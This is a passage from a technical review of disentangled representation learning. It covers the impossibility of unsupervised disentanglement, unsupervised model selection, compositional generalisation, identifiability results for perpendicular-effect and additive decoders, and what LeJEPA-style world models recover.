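No method was consistently best, and the methods differed less than one would expect from the papers that introduced them. On average over scores and data sets, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in a model's scores, and the objective and regularization strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and a lucky run with a bad setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

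The shares behind these averages vary widely. On the car pictures, the objective explained 1% of the variance in the score that Higgins and colleagues introduced with the beta-VAE. On the dSprites version with backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*, it explained 89% of the variance in the same score. For DCI disentanglement alone, objective and strength together explained between 42% and 89%, with an average of about 73% over the seven data sets. Chance therefore has a large effect, but its size depends on the pictures and the score. The shares would also change if other strengths were tested, since strengths that are close together would explain little of the variance.

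### Choosing a run without labels

When runs vary this much, someone who trains several models needs a way to pick the good ones without the labels that disentanglement scores require. Locatello and colleagues looked for substitutes that can be computed from the pictures alone, such as reconstruction error and divergence from the prior, but found no clear pattern linking these quantities to the scores.

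They also tried to transfer settings from data with labels to data without. In each of 10,000 trials they picked a seed, a score and a data set at random and found the method and strength that scored highest there. Then they took a model with those settings from another randomly drawn seed and compared it with a model picked blindly. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well:

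| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Ties count as successes, so blind choice would succeed at least 50% of the time. The 80.7% shows that good settings exist and that labels can find them, though blind choice still does better in about one trial in five. The right-hand column applies to someone who tunes a method on toy pictures and then uses it on new ones, and there the advantage is small. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models, adding photographs of a real robotic arm and a seventh score. The results were nearly the same, with 81.9% in the best case and 52.7% in the worst.

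Part of the drop between scores probably arises because the scores themselves disagree. The extended study shows two models of the coloured solids that look about equally well separated when their variables are changed one at a time. The first has a mutual information gap of 0.66 and the second 0.33, but the second has the higher DCI disentanglement, 0.94 against 0.77. There is therefore little reason to expect a setting chosen by one of these scores to be the best on the other.

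Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for around 0.01% to 0.5% of the pictures, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven data sets. For a collection the size of dSprites, that is between 70 and 3,700 pictures. A few labels may therefore be enough, but someone must already know which factors to label, and in a world model whose structure formed without labels, those factors may be what a reader wants to find out. The 2019 paper also recommended other sources of information, including the order of events in time and the effects of a learner's own actions.

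All of this evidence comes from an easy case. The pictures are mostly synthetic, with a handful of independent factors whose values are equally common. Locatello and colleagues list these among the limits of their study. They also tested only one architecture, so a network with better-suited inductive biases might do better than any of the 12,000.

### Ranking runs by agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) replied on model selection in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposing to choose models without labels by comparing them with one another. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled representations are all alike, while every entangled one is entangled in its own way, an idea adapted from the first line of *Anna Karenina*. If so, a run that agrees with other runs is probably disentangled.

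The procedure has four steps:

1. Train models with several settings, and with several seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with a number of others that have the same settings and different seeds.
3. For each pair, feed both models the same pictures and measure how similarly each latent variable of one responds to each latent variable of the other. The sign doesn't matter, so a variable for size and one for minus size count as the same.
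4. Give each model the median of its pairwise scores.

The pairwise score is high if every variable has one clear partner in the other model. It ignores uninformative variables, those that stay close to the prior. For each remaining variable $k$ in either model, let $r_k$ be its highest similarity to any variable of the other model, and $s_k$ the sum of all its similarities. With $d_i$ and $d_j$ informative variables in the two models, the score is

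$$\text{UDR}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_i + d_j} \sum_k \frac{r_k^2}{s_k}.$$

For two runs on the pictures of the square, we can measure similarity by correlation. If both runs store size and position separately, in any order, each variable has similarity 1 to its partner and 0 to the other variable, so the score is 1. If the second run instead stores the 45-degree mixtures, all similarities are about 0.71. Each variable contributes 0.5/1.41, so the score falls to about 0.35.

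*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) states the two assumptions the method depends on: disentangled representations must resemble each other apart from order and sign, and entangled ones must differ from run to run. Duan and colleagues base the first on the analysis by Rolínek and colleagues. If the diagonal posterior fixes the axes, successful runs should all find the same ones. The second assumption has less theoretical support. It draws on experiments in which networks trained on the same task learned different internal representations, and on the observation that a VAE whose axes are not fixed may end up at any rotation.

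Duan and colleagues compared UDR with label-based scores on models that Locatello and colleagues had trained. UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those of four label-based scores, or 0.60 when models were also compared across settings. The label-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with each other, so UDR agreed with them almost as well as they agreed among themselves. UDR's correlation with the mutual information gap alone ranged from 0.37 to 0.81, depending on the method, the data set and the version of UDR. Five comparisons per model gave most of the benefit. In one test, the correlation was 0.51 with five comparisons and 0.61 with 45.

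UDR is progress on a problem that the 2019 study had called unsolved, but it measures something narrower than disentanglement. Two runs that both stored the sum and the difference of size and position would also score 1, and a linear VAE would produce such runs if those mixtures were the principal components. In the example of the two programmers, UDR would give the same ranking for both collections, as any method without labels must.

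Duan and colleagues partly accept this. They don't want to require one correct list of factors, because colour, for example, can be described equally well by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. On that view, variables are good if they are stable, though people may still have no names for them.

UDR also has practical limits. It can't identify a single good run among bad ones, because no other run has learned similar variables. It also tends to give higher scores to models that leave factors out, since a model with three clean variables often scores higher than one with five slightly mixed ones. The user can correct for this by comparing only models with the same number of informative variables. UDR also requires training every model several times, which is practical for small pictures but could take too much compute for a large world model.

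Locatello and colleagues mention UDR in their 2020 study as a possible way to select stable settings, but still list selection without labels as unsolved. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) proposes comparing how models change during training instead, and describes the problem as far from solved.

### Whether separated factors save labels later

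Researchers had also promised practical benefits from disentanglement, chiefly that later tasks would need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this on a simple task, predicting the true factors from the representation. They trained two kinds of predictor on between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples and measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient.

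The measure is rough. A representation that gives 30% accuracy with 100 examples and 32% with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.94, while one that goes from 60% to 90% has only 0.67, although it is better at both sizes. Locatello and colleagues noticed this effect in some AnnealedVAE models. The coloured solids were a partial exception to their negative result, since higher scores there went with higher efficiency for predictors made of decision trees. This makes sense because a decision tree splits on one variable at a time and so benefits from having each factor in its own variable, whereas a linear predictor can easily undo a linear mixture.

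The researchers also cautioned that their models did not reliably disentangle anything, so tests of them give little evidence about what well-separated factors would do. Models trained with some labels might give a different result, and the researchers had not tested uses such as interpretability and fairness. But they also doubted whether the beta-VAE's earlier successes in applications were due to disentanglement at all.

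By the 2020 version, Locatello and colleagues had become more favourable towards disentanglement. They cite compelling evidence from van Steenkiste and colleagues that disentangled models need fewer examples on visual reasoning puzzles, where a program has to work out which factors change across a series of pictures. They also cite their own work on fairness, in which separation helped to limit the influence of a sensitive attribute on predictions. In reinforcement learning, Duan and colleagues found that an agent built on the best-ranked model needed about 66% fewer steps to reach 90% success than one built on the worst. Separation tends to help with tasks that depend on how the information is arranged. It helps less when a task only requires the information to be present and there are enough labels to extract it.

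### New combinations of factors

The boldest promise was that a model with separate variables for shape and position could handle a shape in a place where it had never seen that shape, because it would know both ingredients. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by leaving combinations out of the training pictures and asking the trained models to reconstruct them. On dSprites there were three levels of difficulty:

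- One small region is missing, for example small ellipses in one corner within a certain range of rotations. They had divided the values of the five factors into 243 combinations and removed one.
- A whole range is missing. The model sees squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but never a square on the right.
- Nothing at all appears on the right during training. This goes beyond recombination, since some positions are entirely new.

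The models were ordinary VAEs, beta-VAEs and FactorVAEs, with widely varying degrees of disentanglement. All of them succeeded at the first level and failed at the second and third, and more disentangled models did no better. The result was the same on coloured solids. When the training data included oblong shapes in some colours, and the remaining colours only on other shapes, the model replaced the missing combinations with ones from its training data.

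None of these models was perfectly disentangled, so Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder alone, with the true factors as inputs. Its reconstruction error was lower than the other models', but it still could not draw the missing square. They then tried a task that requires recombination, in which a network redraws one picture with one property taken from a second. The network learned highly separated variables but failed in the same way when a range of combinations was missing from training. Its error was 346 on the new combinations and 50 on the training pictures. When only one small region was missing, the error was 13.7 on the new combinations and 36.6 on the training pictures.

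Networks probably succeed at the first level by interpolating. A missing ellipse has many near neighbours in the training data, and a network can blend what it learned from them whether its variables are separate or mixed. A square on the right has no such neighbours, and training does not constrain what the decoder draws for that pair of inputs. Even if the inputs are separate, a flexible network may process them together. Montero and colleagues suggest that a model may also need a mechanism that combines the variables while keeping them independent.

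When the models failed, those with mixed variables tended to draw a vague blob in the correct place. Those with better-separated variables drew a crisp picture of the most similar shape they had seen there, which looked like a confident answer but was wrong. In principle, the encoder could be assigning the wrong values to a new combination, or the decoder could be unable to draw the right ones. *Lost in Latent Space*, by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, later took up this question. An encoder fault would be worse for reading the variables, because the variables themselves would then describe the scene incorrectly. The decoder trained on the true factors shows that a decoder can fail even when given the correct values.

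Later authors have mostly accepted the negative result. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) concludes that the early evidence for disentangled VAEs was not robust across levels of difficulty. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship unclear, and says the hard cases are those where factors interact, meaning that one factor's effect on the picture depends on another's value. In dSprites, for example, shape and rotation interact because a quarter turn leaves a square unchanged but lays a heart on its side.

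## Assuming that each factor or object acts separately on the image

Restricting the class of decoders a learner considers can rule out the false solutions behind the 2019 impossibility theorem. Linear decoders can't describe even one moving square, so several groups have looked for wider classes. Most of their conditions formalize the intuition that each factor or object contributes separately to the image.

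### Factors with perpendicular effects

In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) use the example of a party where several people talk at once while microphones record the mixture. Each speaker's contribution to the recordings depends on where they stand, and unless someone arranged the guests around the microphones, one speaker's position should not be tuned to another's. Gresele and colleagues turn this into the condition that the columns of the Jacobian, each giving the effect of one factor, are perpendicular at every point. "Independent" in the method's name refers to these effects, not to the statistics of the factors. Part of the justification is that two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular.

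The white square meets the condition. When it grows around its centre, pixels light up along its left and right edges. When it moves to the right, pixels light up on the right edge and go dark on the left, so the pixel-by-pixel products of the two changes cancel. But if "position" meant the position of the left edge, growth would light up pixels on the right without changing those on the left, and the products would no longer cancel. The condition therefore allows only one of two descriptions that a person might find equally natural.

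To measure how far a decoder $f$ with Jacobian $J$ is from the ideal, Gresele and colleagues use

$$c = \sum_i \log \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i} \right\| - \log |\det J|.$$

The first term is the log volume of a rectangular box whose sides are as long as the columns, and the second is the log volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The difference is 0 if the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For two columns that meet at an angle $\theta$, it equals $-\log \sin\theta$, which is about 0.35 at 45 degrees. Reordering the factors or stretching each one separately does not change the difference.

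This measure can detect that the factors $u_1$ and $u_2$ of the second programmer, who computes size and position from them by way of bell curves, are scrambled. Suppose that size and position change the picture in perpendicular directions and equally strongly. At $u = (0.84, 0.84)$, the angle between the effects of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is about 139 degrees, and $c$ is about 0.43. At $u = (0.50, 0.84)$ the effects happen to be perpendicular, so a check at a single point could miss the mixture. Gresele and colleagues therefore average $c$ over the data.

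They proved that this average is positive for two standard families of false solutions. One is the detour through bell curves, for which the proof requires that the true decoder preserve all angles locally (a conformal map) and that the rotation mix at least one factor that doesn't follow a bell curve. The other, the Darmois construction, replaces the first observed number by its percentile, the second by its percentile among cases with the same first number, and so on. The resulting variables are always independent, even if they are unrelated to the factors. In experiments with five or seven factors, subtracting $c$ from the training objective helped networks recover the true factors. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to observations with more dimensions than factors, such as pictures. However, Gresele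 and colleagues did not prove that no other false solutions remain, so their result is weaker than identifiability.

### The assumptions of the 2026 theorem

Simon and colleagues supplied an identifiability proof in 2026, and it also covers factors that are statistically dependent. It rests on three main conditions:

- **Perpendicular effects.** For any two factors and at every point, $\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0$.
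- **No purely joint variation.** Take two decoders in the allowed class that produce the same pictures from different variables. At each picture, the directions in which one set of variables acts are a rotated copy of the directions for the other set. Call this rotation $R(u)$. If all derivatives of $R$ with respect to single variables vanish at a point, all its mixed derivatives must vanish there too: $\partial_i^k R(u) = 0$ for all $i$ and all $k \geq 1$ implies $\partial^\alpha R(u) = 0$ for all $|\alpha| \geq 1$.
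- **All combinations occur.** The factors have a bounded range that becomes a cube once each factor is stretched separately, so every value of one factor can appear with every value of the others.

The decoder must also be real-analytic, so its behaviour near one point determines its behaviour everywhere, and it must stay invertible when factors reach the ends of their ranges.

The second condition is the least intuitive. It forbids, for example, an $R$ that turns the directions by the angle $u_1 u_2$. Starting from $(0, 0)$, this angle changes only if both variables change. Simon and colleagues argue that such an effect would belong to a group of factors but to none of its members, which would contradict the idea that each factor has its own mechanism.

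The third condition is weaker than independence. Altitude and temperature are correlated, but they meet the condition because unusual combinations are possible, such as a heated room on a mountain. If one factor strictly determines another, the condition fails, and no one could tell from the data that there are two factors.

Simon and colleagues use a ball on a field to show why they need such a condition. One can describe the ball's position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates or by its distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, the two variables have perpendicular effects, because moving away from the centre is always at right angles to circling it. On a rectangular field, however, every horizontal coordinate can occur with every vertical one, while the largest distances occur only in the directions of the corners. The third condition therefore selects the horizontal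 and vertical coordinates.

The variables that these conditions select depend on the shape of the field. If the ball rolled only along a quarter-circle bend of a running track, every distance from the centre of the bend would occur with every direction, but some horizontal coordinates would never occur with some vertical ones. The conditions would then select distance and direction instead of horizontal and vertical position, even though the ball and the camera were the same.

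The proof compares two decoders that satisfy the conditions and produce the same pictures:

1. A function $h$ converts the variables of one decoder into those of the other. After the separate stretching, $h$ maps a cube onto itself.
2. Because $h$ is smooth and invertible up to the boundary, it takes faces of the cube to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners.
3. On each face, this forces one direction of the first set to line up with one direction of the second. An edge lies on all but one of the possible kinds of face, so all but one of the directions line up there, and the last has no other choice. Along every edge, $R$ therefore only reorders the variables and changes signs.
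4. At a corner, one edge leaves in each coordinate direction, so $R$ stays constant when any single variable changes. By the second condition, its mixed derivatives vanish as well.
5. A real-analytic function whose derivatives all vanish at one point is constant. The reordering found at the corner therefore holds throughout the cube.

Each learned variable is then an invertible function of exactly one factor. A companion result allows factors with unbounded ranges, as long as the factors are independent and at most one is normally distributed.

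### The experiment with 720 flows

To test the theorem, Simon and colleagues trained normalizing flows, the invertible networks that do not normally separate factors. They generated data by passing 3, 6 or 9 factors, either independent or dependent, through conformal maps or more general functions with perpendicular effects. When the factors were dependent, they mixed in some evenly spread data so that every combination of values could occur. They trained flows with and without the penalty $c$, with 30 runs for each of the 24 combinations of settings, for a total of 720 models.

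All the models fitted the data about equally well, but the flows without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. With the penalty, recovery was often close to perfect, and about as good for dependent factors as for independent ones. The averages for six independent factors, with two kinds of VAE for comparison, were as follows:

| Model | Mean correlation coefficient | DCI disentanglement | Mutual information gap |
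|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without penalty | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Flow with penalty | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

This is strong evidence that the penalty works when the assumptions hold, because Simon and colleagues built the data to satisfy them. It is little evidence that the penalty would work on images. Each observation was a list of only as many numbers as there were factors, and the penalty requires the full Jacobian at every training step, which takes too much computation for images. The range of the learned variables also sometimes folded over itself during training, so the researchers added a second penalty that keeps points near the edge of the data at the edge of that range. This second penalty requires some prior knowledge of the data, and even with it, the results were weaker with nine factors.

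### Whether the theorem overturns the impossibility result

Simon and colleagues' result is compatible with the 2019 theorem, although they present it as a direct challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The theorem allows disentanglement with an inductive bias, and their three conditions are such a bias. They write that their first assumption shifts the bias from the statistics of the factors to the factors' effects.

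The two programmers' collections show that the results are compatible. Both collections contain every combination of size and position and every combination of $u_1$ and $u_2$, but only size and position act perpendicularly. A learner that relies on the new theorem would therefore return size and position for both collections, which is still the wrong answer for the second. Simon and colleagues could reply that $u_1$ and $u_2$ were never proper factors, since they define factors as having perpendicular effects. That makes the answer correct by definition. They have added a precise statement of one sufficient bias, whereas the diagonal posterior of a VAE pushes only approximately in the same direction.

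Earlier work had shown that perpendicular effects and independent factors are not sufficient on their own. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proved identifiability for conformal maps, but only local identifiability for the wider class of maps with perpendicular effects. In the local version, if the decoder stays fixed near the ends of the factors' ranges, no gradual change elsewhere can preserve both the data and the perpendicular effects. Buchholz and colleagues also constructed false solutions in which the changes extend to the ends of the ranges.

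In three dimensions, their construction works like a globe. Suppose the observations are points in space whose distribution looks the same from every direction, and the factors are distance from the centre, latitude and longitude, each converted to a percentile. These factors are independent and act in perpendicular directions. Tilting the globe's axis gives a new latitude and longitude that are also independent and act in perpendicular directions, but each depends on both of the old ones. Because the distribution looks the same from every direction, the original axis cannot be identified from the data.

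The condition on joint variation does not exclude this case, because it applies only at points where $R$ stays constant as each variable changes alone. There are no such points here, since the angle between the old north and the new north varies along every circle of latitude. Requiring the decoder to stay invertible at the ends of the ranges does exclude the case, because all longitudes give the same point at a pole. Buchholz and colleagues note that their false solutions cannot be extended invertibly to the closed range. But this requirement also excludes an ordinary factor such as the full rotation of an object, since 0 and 360 degrees give the same picture.

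### Whether real factors act perpendicularly

Even simple pictures can violate the first assumption. If an oval is twice as long as it is wide, has edges that fade like a bell curve, and is tilted by 45 degrees, moving it horizontally and moving it vertically change the pixels in directions about 127 degrees apart. Moving it along its long and short axes would change the pixels in perpendicular directions, but those axes turn with the oval. dSprites, the field's standard benchmark, includes tilted ovals, so its horizontal and vertical positions do not meet the assumption exactly.

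Lighting and shape overlap more. The brightness of a matte wall depends on the angle between the wall and the light, so turning the wall by five degrees can have the same effect on its brightness as moving the lamp five degrees the other way. The two effects are then parallel over the pixels inside the wall. Turning the wall also changes its outline, which may be enough to tell the two effects apart, but not to make them perpendicular.

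Simon and colleagues describe their first assumption as a criterion for what should count as a factor, not as a property to check in a data set, and they do not measure how lighting and shape act in photographs. They support the assumption by citing Wei and colleagues, who used a similar constraint to separate factors in an image generator. That work shows that the constraint can be useful, but not that the properties people name satisfy it. A network trained this way on photographs could learn variables that act perpendicularly and are the same on every run but still mix lighting with shape.

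### Pictures as sums of objects

For a scene with several objects, there is another natural restriction. If two balls are in different places, the picture is the sum of a picture of one ball and a picture of the other. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study decoders that have this form:

$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

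Each block $B$ is a group of latent variables, such as the two coordinates of one ball, and has its own decoder. The researcher chooses the number and size of the blocks in advance. The factors may be statistically dependent, and their range can have almost any connected shape. The true and learned decoders must both be additive, smooth and invertible, and each block's decoder must also be invertible on its own. The network must reconstruct the training pictures perfectly.

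The true decoder must also be "sufficiently nonlinear". If it were linear, one could mix the variables of different balls with any invertible matrix and let the learned decoder undo the mixture, and both decoders would still be sums. With one variable per block, the argument that excludes such mixtures is short. Let $v_i$ be the $i$-th true variable as a function of the learned ones, and let $a$ and $b$ be two learned variables. The learned decoder is a sum, so its mixed derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ is zero. Since it draws the same pictures as the true decoder, the chain rule gives

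$$0 = \sum_i \left[ f_i'(v_i)\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial a\,\partial b} + f_i''(v_i)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial a}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial b} \right].$$

Each $f_i'$ and $f_i''$ is a list with one number per pixel. Sufficient nonlinearity means that these lists are linearly independent, so every coefficient must be zero. In particular, $\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial a}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial b} = 0$, and no true variable can depend on both $a$ and $b$. The condition requires at least as many pixels as lists, but two balls with two coordinates each need only ten pixels.

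In general, each learned block corresponds to one true block, up to reordering and an invertible function within the block. A person could therefore tell which variables belong to which ball, but each ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates might still be mixed.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a learned additive decoder also draws new combinations correctly, as long as they are physically reasonable. Suppose the training pictures show each ball at every height, but never both balls in the upper half. The decoder for each ball has still learned to draw that ball at every height, so adding the two outputs gives the correct picture with both balls high. They also say that separated variables would not be enough without a restriction on the decoder, which fits the failures that Montero and colleagues observed.

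However, those failures involved the shape and position of a single object. An image of a square on the right is not the sum of one image that depends only on shape and another that depends only on position, so shape and position would have to share a block. The theorem's guarantee covers only combinations of different blocks, not new combinations within one.

Lachapelle and colleagues trained additive and ordinary decoders on pictures of two balls, with ten runs for each. They scored how well each learned block predicts its corresponding ball, with 100 as the best score. When the balls moved only vertically and were never both in the upper half, the additive decoders scored 91.5 and the ordinary ones 70.6, although both had a reconstruction error of 0.06. On the missing combinations, with both balls in the upper half, the error rose to 0.11 for additive decoders and 0.18 for ordinary ones.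 Additivity helped, but the trained networks did not achieve the perfect extension to new combinations described in the theorem. When the balls moved both vertically and horizontally, the additive decoders scored 92.2 for independent positions and 99.9 for dependent ones, while the ordinary decoders scored 53.9 and 78.1.

### Objects that share no pixels

*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result under a stricter condition on the decoder, called compositionality, in which a small change can affect each pixel through at most one slot. The paper also assumes irreducibility, which requires the parts of an object to share information. Two lamps that blink separately in a fixed housing would therefore count as two objects. If the housing can move, the lamps share its position, which can make them one object. This definition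 of "object" is precise, but it doesn't always match what people would call an object.

If the true decoder has both properties and the learned one is compositional and invertible, each learned slot captures exactly one true object. This is because splitting an object between two slots would make at least one pixel depend on both slots, which compositionality forbids. Brady and colleagues point out that no object-centric method explicitly optimizes compositionality. Lachapelle and colleagues show that sufficiently smooth compositional decoders are always additive, but not all additive decoders are compositional.

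*Additive Decoders* guarantees only that the decoder can draw new combinations. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) gives conditions under which the whole autoencoder generalizes, so the slots it computes from a new combination of objects also match the true ones. The second guarantee matters more to someone who reads the variables, because a correct drawing is of little help if the encoder computes the wrong slots.

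Occlusion breaks additivity. Suppose one ball contributes a brightness of 0.8 to a pixel and the other contributes 0.6. If the first ball passes in front, the pixel should show 0.8, but the sum is 1.4. To correct this, the decoder for one ball would need the other ball's position as input, so it would no longer depend on its own block alone. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore removed pictures with occlusion from the data in which the balls moved in both directions. Compositionality fails at the edge of the front ball, because the pixels there depend on where that ball ends and on the colour of the ball behind it. If one ball covers another completely, no method can recover the hidden ball's position from that picture.

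Practical object-centric models usually handle occlusion with masks, which determine how much each slot contributes to each pixel. The masks must add up to one, so each mask depends on all the slots, and the decoder is not additive. The proofs therefore don't cover these models, though Lachapelle and colleagues hope that the additive case partly explains why the models work. Their theory also leaves out scenes with a varying number of objects and scenes with two identical objects, where swapping the objects gives the same image.

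### A common form for these conditions

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, bring several of these results into one framework. They define factors by how they act on the observation and allow almost any distribution, provided that each factor can vary a little on its own at every point. A factor can consist of several variables, so it can also be an object. They propose several ways for two factors to be independent in this sense:

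| Type | Condition on the two factors | Relation to other results |
|---|---|---|
| D | They affect no pixel in common. | Generalizes Brady and colleagues |
| H₂ | Their contributions to each pixel add up. | Includes the additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues |
| M | They can share pixels, but neither affects all the pixels that the other affects. | Generalizes earlier results on sparse decoders |
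| S | Any mixture of them increases the total number of pixels that the variables affect. | Allows more overlap than type D |

The theorems share three assumptions: the true factors are independent in one of these senses, no factor can be split into parts that are independent in the same sense, and the learned variables meet the same condition. Under these assumptions, the learned variables match the true factors near every point, though types M and H₂ need some further conditions. If the range of the factors is suitably connected, the match holds everywhere. Type D implies all the others. H₂ also has higher versions, and the next one, H₃, permits interactions that are products of two variables.

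Types M and S are the most relevant to occlusion because they let factors share pixels. For type S, suppose that two factors affect 100 pixels each and share 30 of them. The true variables then have 200 effects on pixels in total. A variable that mixes both factors affects 170 pixels, or 140 if the two effects cancel exactly on all 30 shared pixels. Even with that cancellation, the mixed variable and one unmixed variable would have a total of 240. With two single-variable factors of this size, the true variables have the lowest total as long as they share fewer than 50 pixels.

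Type S is impractical to optimize directly because that requires counting affected pixels under every possible mixture. Matthes and colleagues instead tried a penalty on overlap that Brady and colleagues had used. It worked when the true objects shared few pixels, but training was more likely to get stuck in poor solutions as the overlap grew. The penalty can also be lower for a wrong answer than for the right one, because a network can reduce it by weakening a few large shared effects while leaving many small ones in place.

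Perpendicular effects fit less easily into this framework. Matthes and colleagues define a corresponding type O but prove no identifiability theorem for it, because the condition is too weak without assumptions about how the factors are distributed. Even decoders that preserve all distances locally, a much smaller class, determine the variables only up to a linear mix and a shift. Simon and colleagues therefore also need to know which combinations of values can occur, whereas Lachapelle and colleagues could leave out a quarter of the combinations.

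## Predictive world models and what time and action reveal

The order of a film's frames carries information that the frames alone do not. Suppose the two programmers, whose collections of white squares are indistinguishable, each make a film by picking a new random value for one randomly chosen factor before every frame. In the first film, the square either changes size or moves between frames, but not both. In the second, where the factors are $u_1$ and $u_2$, size and position nearly always change together. The frames have the same distribution in both films, so only their order shows which factors the programmer used.

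### Extra information from time, context and pairs

In 2016, Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced time-contrastive learning, an early method that uses time to separate factors. They cut a recording into segments and trained a network to identify which segment each moment came from. The method relies on the strength of each factor's fluctuations changing from segment to segment. If size fluctuates strongly early in a film and position fluctuates strongly later, the network has to detect both kinds of fluctuation to do well. In theory, the network's features are then linear mixtures of a fixed function of each factor, such as its square, and linear independent component analysis can unmix them.

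Khemakhem and colleagues broadened the idea in 2020 by letting the learner also observe an auxiliary variable, such as the time, a class label or an earlier frame. If the factors are independent given this variable, and their distributions change with it in enough different ways, a VAE whose prior depends on the variable can recover each factor separately, though their order may differ and each may be transformed by its own function.

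Klindt and colleagues, also in 2020, used the fact that most properties of an object in natural video barely change from one frame to the next, while a few change a lot. This sparsity makes it possible to detect a rotation. If size changes by 1 and position stays the same, the absolute changes add up to 1, but the 45-degree mixtures $a$ and $b$ each change by 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A learner trained to keep this total small therefore recovers size and position, up to order and sign.

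In the same year, Locatello and colleagues trained models on pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors, without labeling the factors or saying which ones changed. Training can force some of the model's variables to be equal within each pair, which separates the shared factors from the changed ones. The pairs have to vary enough, because if size and position always change together, the model can't separate them.

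These methods all depend on some unevenness in the world. *DSReg* notes that a state has no such unevenness if it follows a Gaussian distribution and changes by Gaussian noise in the same way at all times.

### What LeJEPA recovers

LeJEPA's main guarantee applies to exactly this even world. The method trains an encoder on pairs of related observations, such as successive video frames. It pulls the latent variables of the two frames together and pushes the variables, over the whole data set, towards independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the push towards bell curves, the encoder could output the same numbers for every frame and match them perfectly. If $z$ and $z'$ are the true states behind the two frames, $N$ is the number of variables, and $h$ maps true variables to learned ones, the idealized objective is

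$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}\,\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N).$$

In practice, a penalty replaces the exact constraint. There is no decoder, and this basic version doesn't need a separate prediction network. The state is a single list of variables that aren't grouped by object.

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* makes three general assumptions. The true variables are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each new value is a function of the variable's own previous value plus independent noise. The main theorem also requires bell curves and a specific rule of change:

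$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is fresh bell-curve noise, and $\rho$, which is between 0 and 1 and the same for every variable, is the correlation between successive values. The process that turns states into pictures can be highly nonlinear, as long as some encoder can undo it.

Under these assumptions, the loss is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and it reaches this minimum only if $h(z) = Qz$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$. The proof splits each learned variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of its variance. Its correlation between successive frames is then

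$$w_1\rho + w_2\rho^2 + w_3\rho^3 + \dots$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, a purely linear variable has a correlation of 0.9 and contributes 0.2 to the loss. If half of its variance is quadratic, the correlation falls to 0.855 and the contribution rises to 0.29. Any curved distortion makes a variable harder to predict, so training removes the distortion.

The rotated mixture $a = (s+p)/\sqrt{2}$ has a correlation of (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9, the same as size or position alone. The two programmers' films would become indistinguishable again if the bell-curve values behind their factors drifted by this rule at the same rate, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

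In a second theorem, the researchers prove that, among worlds that meet the three general assumptions, only those with bell-curve variables guarantee linear recovery. Linear independent component analysis, by contrast, works only when the variables don't follow bell curves. The researchers checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, assuming some standard lemmas.

### Tests on artificial data and a robot arm

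The experiments measured how much of the variance in the true variables a linear readout could predict. When a nonlinear network scrambled between 2 and 2,048 artificial variables, a readout from the raw observations explained 73% to 78% of the variance, and a readout from LeJEPA's learned variables explained more than 99.9%. With 4,096 variables, LeJEPA's score fell to 66%, but it rose to 99.9% when the team increased the training batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples. Rotating the learned variables does not lower this score, so these results are not evidence that any single learned variable matches a single true one.

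The team also trained encoders on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from bell curves, so that the data fitted the theorem, the readout explained 95% of the variance at $\rho = 0.99$ and 67% at $\rho = 0.3$. They then used recordings of an arm controlled by a trained program, in which the angles did not follow bell curves, the two joints changed at different rates, and the angles could wrap around. The true angles now explained at most 50% of the variance in the learned variables. With successive frames, the learned variables predicted one joint fairly well (71%) and the other not at all. An agent that pursues goals visits only some of its possible states, so the researchers recommend collecting data with something closer to a random walk.

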